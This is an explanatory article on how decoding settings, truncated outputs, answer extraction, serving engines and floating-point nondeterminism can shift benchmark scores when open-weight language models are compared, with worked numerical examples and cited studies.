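# Decoding settings, truncated outputs and serving software in comparisons of open-weight language models

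## What besides the model can change its benchmark score?

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. People compare these models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a rule for marking the responses. If model A scores 78% and model B scores 74%, we can conclude that A is better at whatever the questions cover only if nothing else about the two runs favoured A.

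Weights do not produce a score by themselves. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and wrote the score of a model m on a benchmark b as a chain of nested steps:

S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))

Here D_b is the dataset, P_b turns each question into a prompt, I_b runs the model on the prompt, E_b extracts and marks the answer, and A_b combines the marks into one number. Only I_b uses the model being tested. In the audit, one choice elsewhere in the chain could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In those extreme cases, the evaluation broke down because a setting did not fit the model, but ordinary runs go through the same chain.

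### One question, from prompt to mark

Take a school problem: a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 25 rolls; how many remain?

A chat model is trained on conversations in a particular layout, with markers for where each turn begins and ends. The prompt template puts the question into that layout and may add instructions or worked examples. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, which the model takes as input. A mismatch at this stage can greatly lower a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one Qwen3-14B model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote out an answer and a program picked the letter from it. It scored 21.1%, about what guessing gives, when the program instead compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first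 position after the chat template. The model often did not put its letter at that position.

For the next position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns these scores into a choice. It usually starts with the softmax formula, which converts scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Token i has score z_i and probability p_i, and every score is divided by the temperature T before sampling. Suppose the model has written "72 − 25 =" and only three next tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

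| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Limit as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| 57 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| 48 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

At T = 1 a random draw gives a wrong number a third of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 13% of the time. The ratio between the top two probabilities is exp(1/T), which is 2.7 at T = 1 and 7.4 at T = 0.5, and grows without limit as T shrinks. At exactly zero the formula breaks down, because it would divide by zero. Software therefore treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to skip the draw and take the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, documents the setting this way. (Greedy decoding helps only when the top token is the right one. If 57 had the highest score, it would be wrong every time.)

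Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, is often used along with temperature. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to cut off the long tail of unlikely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to one and draws from those. With p = 0.95, it keeps all three tokens at T = 1, since the first two add up to only 0.91. At T = 0.5 the first two add up to 0.984, so the software drops the third, 48, provided it applies temperature before top-p.

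A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. *CTRL* (2019) proposed it, with a penalty of about 1.2 alongside greedy decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a form that divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative scores by it, so a penalty of 1 has no effect. The penalty suits mathematics badly because a solution may need to repeat a number. Suppose a solution has already mentioned 47 and must state it again as the final answer. If 47 has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.665 at T = 1, a penalty of 1.2 could lower the score to 1.67 and the probability to 0.587.

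The software appends the chosen token and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-sequence token (a special token that marks the response as finished), the text matches a stop string that the evaluator specified, or the response reaches one of two limits. The output cap, which evaluators set as max_tokens or max_new_tokens, is the largest number of tokens that the model may generate for one response. The context limit is the most text, including the prompt, that the running model can handle. A response that stops at either limit is truncated, and one that the model ends itself is completed. Most software returns a finish reason with the text, typically "stop" or "length", and vLLM records "length" for both limits.

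A finish reason of "stop" does not always mean that the model completed its answer. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* uses the same value for a natural stopping point and a match with a stop string. Berriche and colleagues found that the benchmark RedSage-Bench used a line break as its stop string. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its opening reasoning, so generation halted before any answer appeared. Letting the model finish on its own, giving it enough tokens and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer together raised its score by 85.9 points. Where software reports a stop-string match as "stop", a search for truncated responses would have missed this problem.

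A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. NVIDIA's model card, *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, describes the output as a marked block of thinking followed by the final response. The trace usually counts toward the output cap, so a model can reach the cap before it starts its answer, as happened with every response in a run of Verma's that had a cap of 256 tokens. If evaluators don't set a cap, a default applies. The default in vLLM's sampling parameters is 16 tokens, while Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, has documented a default of about 2,000.

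Next a program must find the answer in the text. Suppose the response ends "so 47 rolls remain from the 6 trays". A rule that takes the last number returns 6. Verma froze one set of responses from Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems like the baker's, and scored the identical text with three rules:

- taking the last number gave 90.37%;
- taking the number after a fixed answer marker gave 87.87%;
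- searching loosely for phrases such as "final answer" or for an equals sign gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up intermediate arithmetic.

Answer extraction can also hide truncation. If a response is cut off after an intermediate step such as "6 × 12 = 72", a rule that takes the last number returns 72, and the results file records a wrong answer even though the model never gave a final one. The extracted answers are then compared with the key, and the marks are combined into a percentage. That percentage also depends on whether the evaluator counts unanswered questions in the denominator.

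### Why open-weight models are especially exposed

An inference engine is the software that runs a model's weights. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines as of January 2026, among them vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. An evaluator can run an engine directly or pay a hosting provider to run the model on its own machines. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), who work for AI Ping, found that 23 of 29 listed providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. AI Ping routes requests between providers, so it has an interest in the differences between them. Providers choose their own context limits, and some store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which saves memory and can change the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism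 in LLM Inference*, found that the number and type of processors can also change a model's responses. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the output text, including the engine, the provider's settings and the hardware.

Evaluators usually access a closed model through its maker's own interface. The maker can change the serving stack without notice, but two evaluators who test the model in the same week mostly get the same one. With open weights, each evaluator assembles a stack and inherits its defaults. For example, vLLM's server applies the sampling defaults that the model's maker published with the weights, unless the evaluator turns this behaviour off. Someone who starts two models with the same command and sets no temperature may therefore be running them at different temperatures.

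Serving engines also differ in which requests they accept. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent requests that listed tools for the model to call. Ollama rejected them for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model generated a token, but the same weights ran on llama.cpp. In its default configuration, vLLM rejected such requests regardless of the model, while SGLang accepted them but returned the call as plain text. The test program logged Ollama's rejections as ordinary turns in which the model called no tool, so a simple count gave 0% to models that had never run. This error is easy to fix once someone notices it, but people may not notice because 0% is a believable score for a small model.

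### Confounds, noise and shifts

A confound is a factor that differs between the compared models and affects their scores, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference in ability. It can arise even when the settings are identical. For example, response length can be a confound when two models share an output cap. Suppose the cap is 2,000 tokens, model A averages 500 tokens per response and model B averages 1,500, and each would solve 80 out of 100 questions without a cap. A always finishes, so it scores 80. B is cut off on 30 questions, including 20 that it would have solved, so it scores 60.

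Whether that 20-point gap is a mistake depends on the claim. A customer who will never pay for more than 2,000 tokens can take it at face value, because it measures accuracy within the cap (the share of all questions answered correctly before the cap, with truncated responses counted as wrong). But it would be false to say that one model can solve more of the problems, because the two models tie on accuracy if allowed to finish. Separate caps can reduce the problem, though they also make the conditions unequal. Pape and colleagues allowed standard models 2,048 tokens and reasoning models 32,768. This suits comparisons of one model across engines, but a comparison between the two groups has to account for the different allowances.

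Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces random variation but does not remove these systematic shifts. At a temperature above zero, each run draws different tokens, so the score varies. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of 16 independent runs has a standard deviation of 2/√16, or half a point. But if the cap lowers B's score by about 20 points in every run, the average is still about 20 points too low. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times at each of several providers, and the results still differed between providers. With greedy decoding, Pape and colleagues often got exactly the same score from all twelve repeats on one engine, while scores differed by as much as 16.6 points between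 engines.

Differences between providers can cause either noise or a systematic shift in scores. A routing service passes each request to one of several providers, so these differences can look like noise within a single evaluation. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) reports inconsistent labels at temperature zero when models labeled the same sentences 100 times through such a service, although for five of the eight models most of the variation arose within providers. The variation caused by switching providers averages out only if the mix of providers stays the same. If most of model A's requests go to one provider and most of model B's to another, the differences become a systematic shift.

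### How decoding, truncation and the serving stack interact

Decoding settings, truncation and serving software often affect one another, so an evaluator can't always correct for one at a time. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it. Greedy decoding involves no random draw that might break the pattern, so a response can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until it reaches the output cap. Qwen warns against greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode for this reason and recommends a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Such a loop appears in the results as truncation, although the decoding setting caused it, and raising the cap mostly makes the loop longer. vLLM has an option that detects loops and ends them early, which saves tokens but still leaves the response without an answer.

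Serving software can change a model's responses even when the evaluator requests the same decoding method. Pape and colleagues requested greedy decoding from every engine, but Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama than under the reference software. The penalty is a plausible cause of the shorter responses, though Ollama also added an extra token to the start of the prompt. Accuracy was about six points lower under Ollama. Because shorter responses reach a given cap less often, an evaluator who looked only at the truncation rate, the share of responses that are truncated, could easily have preferred Ollama's run.

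## Does temperature zero put two models on equal terms?

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero for every model and run the benchmark once. For example, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable models are when the prompt changes, ran every model with greedy decoding and one random seed on the same 500 questions from each dataset. This practice is easy to report in one line, prevents a lucky sample from favouring one model, and takes far less compute than averaging over dozens of runs.

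Greedy decoding also avoids a less obvious problem with sampling, which is that the same temperature can affect two models differently because some models spread their scores further apart. In the baker example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the token 47 a probability of 0.665 at T = 1. Suppose a second model ranks the tokens in the same order but scores them 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 it gives 47 a probability of 0.867, the same as the original model gives at T = 0.5. The second model would make fewer slips in a sampled test without being any better at arithmetic. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, and *Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives this as a reason to trust greedy accuracy.

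Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling. Small numerical differences in the software remain, and they changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes in the repeat runs of *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). But even a repeatable score can differ from how well a model usually does, and the difference can be larger for one model than for another.

### One path per question

Under greedy decoding each question gets one response, so a question that a model gets right in 60% of samples scores either 1 or 0. We might expect it to score 1, since the right answer is the more common one. But greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, and a series of such choices need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model begins the baker problem in one of two ways:

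- with probability 0.6 it starts from the rolls sold, and then gets the right answer a third of the time;
- with probability 0.4 it starts from the trays, and then always gets the right answer.

Sampling gives the right answer in 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 = 60% of responses. Greedy decoding always starts from the rolls sold. If there is then a single wrong continuation with probability 2/3, greedy decoding always takes it, and the question scores 0. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding myopic, whereas sampling one token at a time reproduces the model's probabilities for whole responses exactly.

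For a whole benchmark of n questions, let q_i be the share of samples in which the model gets question i right, and let g_i be 1 if its greedy response is right and 0 if it is wrong. Greedy accuracy minus mean sampled accuracy is

(1/n) Σ (g_i − q_i)

If a model gets question i right in a fraction q_i of samples, a correct greedy answer adds 1 − q_i to the difference between its greedy total and its expected sampled total, and a wrong one subtracts q_i. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right in 60% of samples, so its mean sampled accuracy is 60%. The greedy score overestimates that mean by 15 points if the greedy answers are right on 75 questions, and underestimates it by 10 points if they are right on 50. Two models that tie under sampling could therefore be 25 points apart under greedy decoding.

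Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the difference for seven models, six of them open-weight. They sampled at T = 1 with no top-p cut-off and averaged 128 runs on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Four of the models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
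|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

Greedy decoding scores higher than sampling at T = 1 in every comparison here, by 1.4 to 26.7 points. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling turns Qwen2-7B's 9-point lead over Yi-1.5-6B on GSM8K into a deficit of about 1 point, and Llama-3-8B's 10-point lead over Yi-1.5-6B on HumanEval into a 4-point deficit. Elsewhere, sampling sometimes scores higher, as it did for Llama-3-8B on a corrected subset of MMLU (50.7% against 47.8%). Many developers recommend temperatures below 1, so these differences are probably larger than an evaluator would see at 0.6 or 0.7.

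A correct answer under greedy decoding can also be a fluke. In one GSM8K question, Manny's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and his parents won't sign him up again if he pays more than $10 per class he attends. How many can he miss? He has to attend at least six, so the answer is 4. Qwen2-7B got this right under greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Its greedy response subtracted the $6 price of a class from the $10 limit, which happens to give 4.

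### Why greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model

At temperature zero, a reasoning model may get stuck repeating itself and never reach an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with a cap of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from, looped in 4%. All nine models looped less as the temperature rose.

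Pipis and colleagues trace some of this to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text moves forward with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so the model gives it a probability of 0.3. The right step forward is harder to learn because it differs from problem to problem, and a model that can't distinguish it among n possible steps gives each one 0.7/n. With n = 2, each forward step has a probability of 0.35, so greedy decoding moves forward. With n = 3, each has only 0.233, so greedy decoding restates the fact, even though the model still puts 70% of its probability on moving forward. Greedy decoding makes the same choice each time the text returns to that point. If the probabilities stayed fixed, sampling would restate the fact ten times in a row with a probability of 0.3^10, or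 about six in a million.

In practice they don't stay fixed, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues had found in older models.

A loop can also start when no step is hard. If several next steps are about equally good, a trained model slightly favours one of them, and it tends to favour the same one each time it returns to the choice. Pipis and colleagues trained small models to search a graph with five branches and to return to the start after each dead end. Under greedy decoding, the models kept taking the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At temperatures above zero, they reached it in about 99%.

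Sampling does not stop every loop, though. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Once a loop began, one token had nearly all the probability at each step, so a random draw was unlikely to break the pattern. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at T = 1.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports accuracy under greedy decoding and under sampling at T = 0.6 for two models after further training. For Qwen2.5-Math, average accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two settings. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which fell into endless repetition under greedy decoding, it differed by 12 to 18 points. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding would therefore change the gap between these models by at least 10 points.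 Although greedy decoding removes sampling noise, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's greedy scores also depended more on the random seed used in training, with a spread between seeds of 2.7 to 9.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 under sampling.

### What developers recommend

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, greedy decoding led to more repetition and to scores that varied significantly between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The company therefore used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, drew between 4 and 64 responses per question, and averaged the scores. It drew 64 for AIME, where each test has few questions. Qwen's warning about Qwen3, on the model card that NVIDIA hosts, also mentions both repetition and "performance degradation".

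Recommendations for other models vary widely. The Llama and Mistral values below are listed in La Rosa (2026), *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. ("Truncation" here means removing unlikely tokens before each draw, as top-p does, not cutting responses short.) The settings for Qwen3 with thinking off come from Qwen's documentation.

| Model and mode | Temperature | Top-p |
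|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking off, reasoning tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 or 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6 | not listed |
| Mistral instruct models | 0.15 | not listed |

Qwen3.6 has two top-p values because one part of its card gives 0.95 and another gives 1.0, as a user, PhilippeEiffel, pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*. Only Mistral's setting comes close to greedy decoding. At T = 0.15, a token whose score is one higher than another's is nearly 800 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at T = 1.

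### When a higher temperature breaks a model

Even if greedy decoding puts some models at a disadvantage, a shared temperature above zero can do the same to others. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tasks were 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Thinking was off, and the output caps were 512 and 1,024 tokens. Seven of the models ran at four quantization levels, from 8 bits per weight to 3.

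When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3-7B. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Far more of the six models' responses reached the length cap or contained no answer the program could read, but the models did not give wrong answers more often. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's responses began sensibly and then turned into strings of unrelated words.

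Quantization did not change which models collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at all four quantization levels, and none of the other six models tested this way lost more than 12 points at any level. Post-training seems to matter more, since Hermes-3-8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost only half as much.

La Rosa's results show how easily a choice of temperature can decide a comparison. These are the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, in percent, averaged over quantization levels:

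| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |
| T = 0.7 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| T = 1.0 | 39.7 | 45.7 | −6.0 |
| T = 1.3 | 7.0 | 45.3 | −38.3 |

The gaps in the first three rows are uncertain because they come from only 50 questions, all about business. The large drop at T = 1.3 is not in doubt, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points on another 50 questions from all 14 subjects. On GSM8K, Hermes-3-8B led Qwen3.5-9B by 82.0% to 78.0% under greedy decoding but trailed it by 71.3% to 81.3% at T = 0.7. Hermes scored 77.3% in a separate run at T = 0.7, still behind Qwen.

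Truncation samplers recovered much of the accuracy lost at high temperature. Min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at T = 1.3 from 7.0% to 39.5%, while top-p raised it to only 16.0%. On six models that held their accuracy, applying a truncation sampler after the temperature never gained more than 3.3 points at T = 0.7 or 1.0, although the sample was too small to rule out gains of up to 9 points. The contradiction in the Qwen3.6 card therefore probably matters little if that model is stable at T = 1, which La Rosa did not test.

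An evaluator can look for a collapse without knowing the right answers by counting invalid replies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) studied whether models can randomize their choices in matching pennies, a game in which an opponent can exploit a predictable player. For each open-weight model, Foster kept a temperature above zero only if at least 95% of the replies in an initial block were valid, and tested no higher temperatures after one failed. That threshold was reasonable because, with reasoning off, a model only had to reply with one letter. On La Rosa's MMLU-Pro questions, the same threshold would exclude ten of the thirteen models even at a temperature of 0.7, because long responses hit the cap and some models write their answers in a form that the program cannot read. On such tasks, a sharp rise in invalid replies from one temperature to the next is a better warning sign.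 The final score should still count invalid replies as wrong, because leaving them out would hide the failures that the screening is meant to find.

### Three policies for choosing the settings

The simplest policy is to run every model at the same setting. This measures how the models perform at that setting, which is what someone who will run them all that way needs to know. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends putting a trained model and its baseline through an identical evaluation, because a number from someone else's paper often reflects a different method. But the same temperature can affect models very differently. For example, temperature zero can send one model into loops, and T = 1.3 can turn another's output into nonsense. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing a temperature at which every compared model is stable. This often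 works for standard models of similar design, but it is hard to find one value that suits both a reasoning model and a Mistral model with a recommended temperature of 0.15.

Using each developer's recommended settings tests the models as their makers intend them to be run. This is also close to how many people run them, since vLLM's server applies the published defaults. It does let developers choose the conditions of their own test, and they may have chosen settings that suit popular benchmarks, but users can copy those settings and get whatever benefit they bring. The evaluator should still fix the prompt, the cap and the number of runs, and record which version of the model card the values came from. Scores copied from developers' papers are no substitute for running the models this way. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists the settings behind published AIME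 scores and finds no common standard for temperature, top-p, length or number of responses.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to tune the settings for each model. The evaluator tries the same list of settings on held-out questions that don't count toward the final score, then runs the best one on the test questions. This measures what a careful user could get out of each model, but few users tune anything, and the winning setting may have won by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each held-out score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. Using separate test questions keeps this error out of the final score, though the choice of setting may still be poor. The search also has to be equally thorough for everything being compared. La Rosa describes a reanalysis of min-p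 that searched the same number of settings for every sampler and found min-p's reported gains indistinguishable from those of its rivals.

The developers' settings are the best default for a claim about what most users will get, especially with reasoning models. If the claim is about the best performance a model can reach, it makes sense to tune the settings.

### Repeating the comparison under a second policy

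Since each policy can favour one of the models, a conclusion is safer if it holds under two of them. Write A₁ and A₂ for model A's accuracy under the two policies, and B₁ and B₂ for model B's. The change in the gap is

(A₂ − B₂) − (A₁ − B₁) = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changes the gap between two models only if one loses more points than the other. In the GSM8K results of Song and colleagues, Qwen2-7B loses 11.5 points and Yi-1.5-6B loses 1.4, so Qwen's lead of 9.0 points becomes a deficit of 1.1. Mistral-7B loses 3.9 points, so Qwen's lead over it shrinks from 37.6 points to 30.0. An evaluator could safely report that Qwen2-7B beats Mistral-7B on this benchmark, but would have to add "under greedy decoding" to the claim that it beats Yi-1.5-6B.

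The evaluator should look at both the sign and the rough size of the gap. If the sign holds but the gap halves, the results show which model is ahead but not by how much. A change of sign matters only if the gap has changed by more than chance would produce. Hermes-3-8B's greedy lead over Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was two questions out of 50. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can resample the questions with replacement, keeping all the results for a question together, and see how much the change in the gap varies.

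The two policies also have to differ substantially, because moving from T = 0.6 to T = 0.7 will rarely reveal anything. For standard models, the developers' settings and greedy decoding make a good pair, and the greedy run takes little extra compute. For reasoning models, a greedy run mostly shows which model loops more, so a common temperature at which all of them are stable is a better choice. Everything else should stay the same, so that any change in the gap between models comes from the decoding settings. Even if the two policies agree, they may share a confound, such as an output cap that cuts off one model more often than the other.

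## Why do outputs at temperature zero still differ between runs?

The same model and prompt often produce different text between runs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The software does not always add the same numbers in the same order, so the scores shift slightly, and sometimes a small shift changes which token scores highest.

### How a rounding error changes a response

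A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens twice more, so the total is 100. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs instead, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 and 0.4 + 0.4 makes 0.8. Adding these two results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of storing such numbers, is therefore non-associative, which means (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

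Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of a paper on numerical nondeterminism, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

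The order depends on how the software divides the work. An engine usually processes several requests as a batch. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models), and many kernels adapt to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two cores. For one row, the kernel gives each core a pair of numbers and adds the two results. For four rows, it gives each core whole rows to add from left to right. With the three-digit numbers above, the same row would total 101 in the small batch and 100 in the large one.

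These differences usually don't change the text, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But Yuan and colleagues show two responses to the same question that split at a near-tie. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, it chose "have", which had 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The gap between the two scores, calculated from the softmax formula, was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first response and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can close a gap of that size.

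Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched runs of five open-weight models with a reference run, counting steps only up to the first difference in each response. The token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of those steps. For the Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models, the two competing tokens were always among the three most probable.

Small rates like these add up over a long response. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token response would stay the same 37% of the time, and a 2,000-token response about once in 22,000 runs. These figures are a rough guide because real changes cluster at near-ties, but they help explain why reasoning models, which write long responses, vary more.

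Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the two responses rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again batched with other requests. The two responses to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

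### Same batch, same result

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He rejects the common "concurrency + floating point" explanation, which attributes the differences to the GPU's parallelism. Thousands of threads work at once, and if the order in which they finish varies between runs, so does the order of the additions. He quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation.

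He accepts that some kernels behave this way because they use atomic adds, which add each core's result to a total as soon as it is ready. But a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into token scores, usually contains no atomic adds. He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. A server that receives the same batch twice should therefore return the same outputs. A user, however, controls only one request in the batch. The others depend on how busy the server is, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of addition.

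Later measurements support this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B twice on the same sequences, processing one sequence at a time, and the top token was the same at all 32,640 steps. When they put the sequences in batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 steps. At each of those steps, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

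*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models that used software tools at temperature zero. Each model received 60 pairs of identical prompts, and only 31 to 46 of those pairs, depending on the model, matched in number of steps and tokens. But when the experimenters reran 80 tasks, they reproduced all 80 exactly. Whether outputs match may depend on where in the run a prompt falls.

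An evaluator can therefore easily underestimate the variation. Someone who runs the same script twice on the same machine may get the same batches and therefore the same score, as Pape and colleagues often did in their twelve repeats, even though a different batch size could change that score. Even deliberately varying the batch size may not reveal the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this in BF16 and found that the gap between the top two token scores shifted at more than half of the steps for sequences of 256 tokens, but at none for sequences of 512, because at that length the kernels used the same order for every batch size tested.

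### Making the result independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in a forward pass that add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires summing the squares of those numbers. Kernels usually process each list on one core. When there are fewer lists than cores, a fast kernel splits each list across several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version uses the same method for every batch size, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

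In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. For small batches, fast kernels split these sums between cores or switch to different hardware instructions, which may add the products in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration for all batch sizes. It ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library in Thinking Machines Lab's test, but Gond and colleagues measured a 63% slowdown on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B.

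Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant because the sum gets longer as the text grows. An engine may process a long prompt at once or in chunks, and it stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. To keep the order of addition fixed, the batch-invariant kernel puts stored and new results into one layout before adding them, and it splits the sum into pieces of fixed size. For 1,000 tokens, it always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number under another.

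Batch-invariant kernels make outputs repeatable only if the rest of the engine also behaves the same way in each run. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the scheduler and the cache determine which inputs each kernel receives, so they can change the output too.

To test the new kernels, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The standard kernels produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The test used a single prompt and did not score the responses, so it does not show how much benchmark scores would vary.

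Batch invariance slows generation. Generating 1,000 short responses with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's version was 34% slower on average. Gond and colleagues found that throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic result, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

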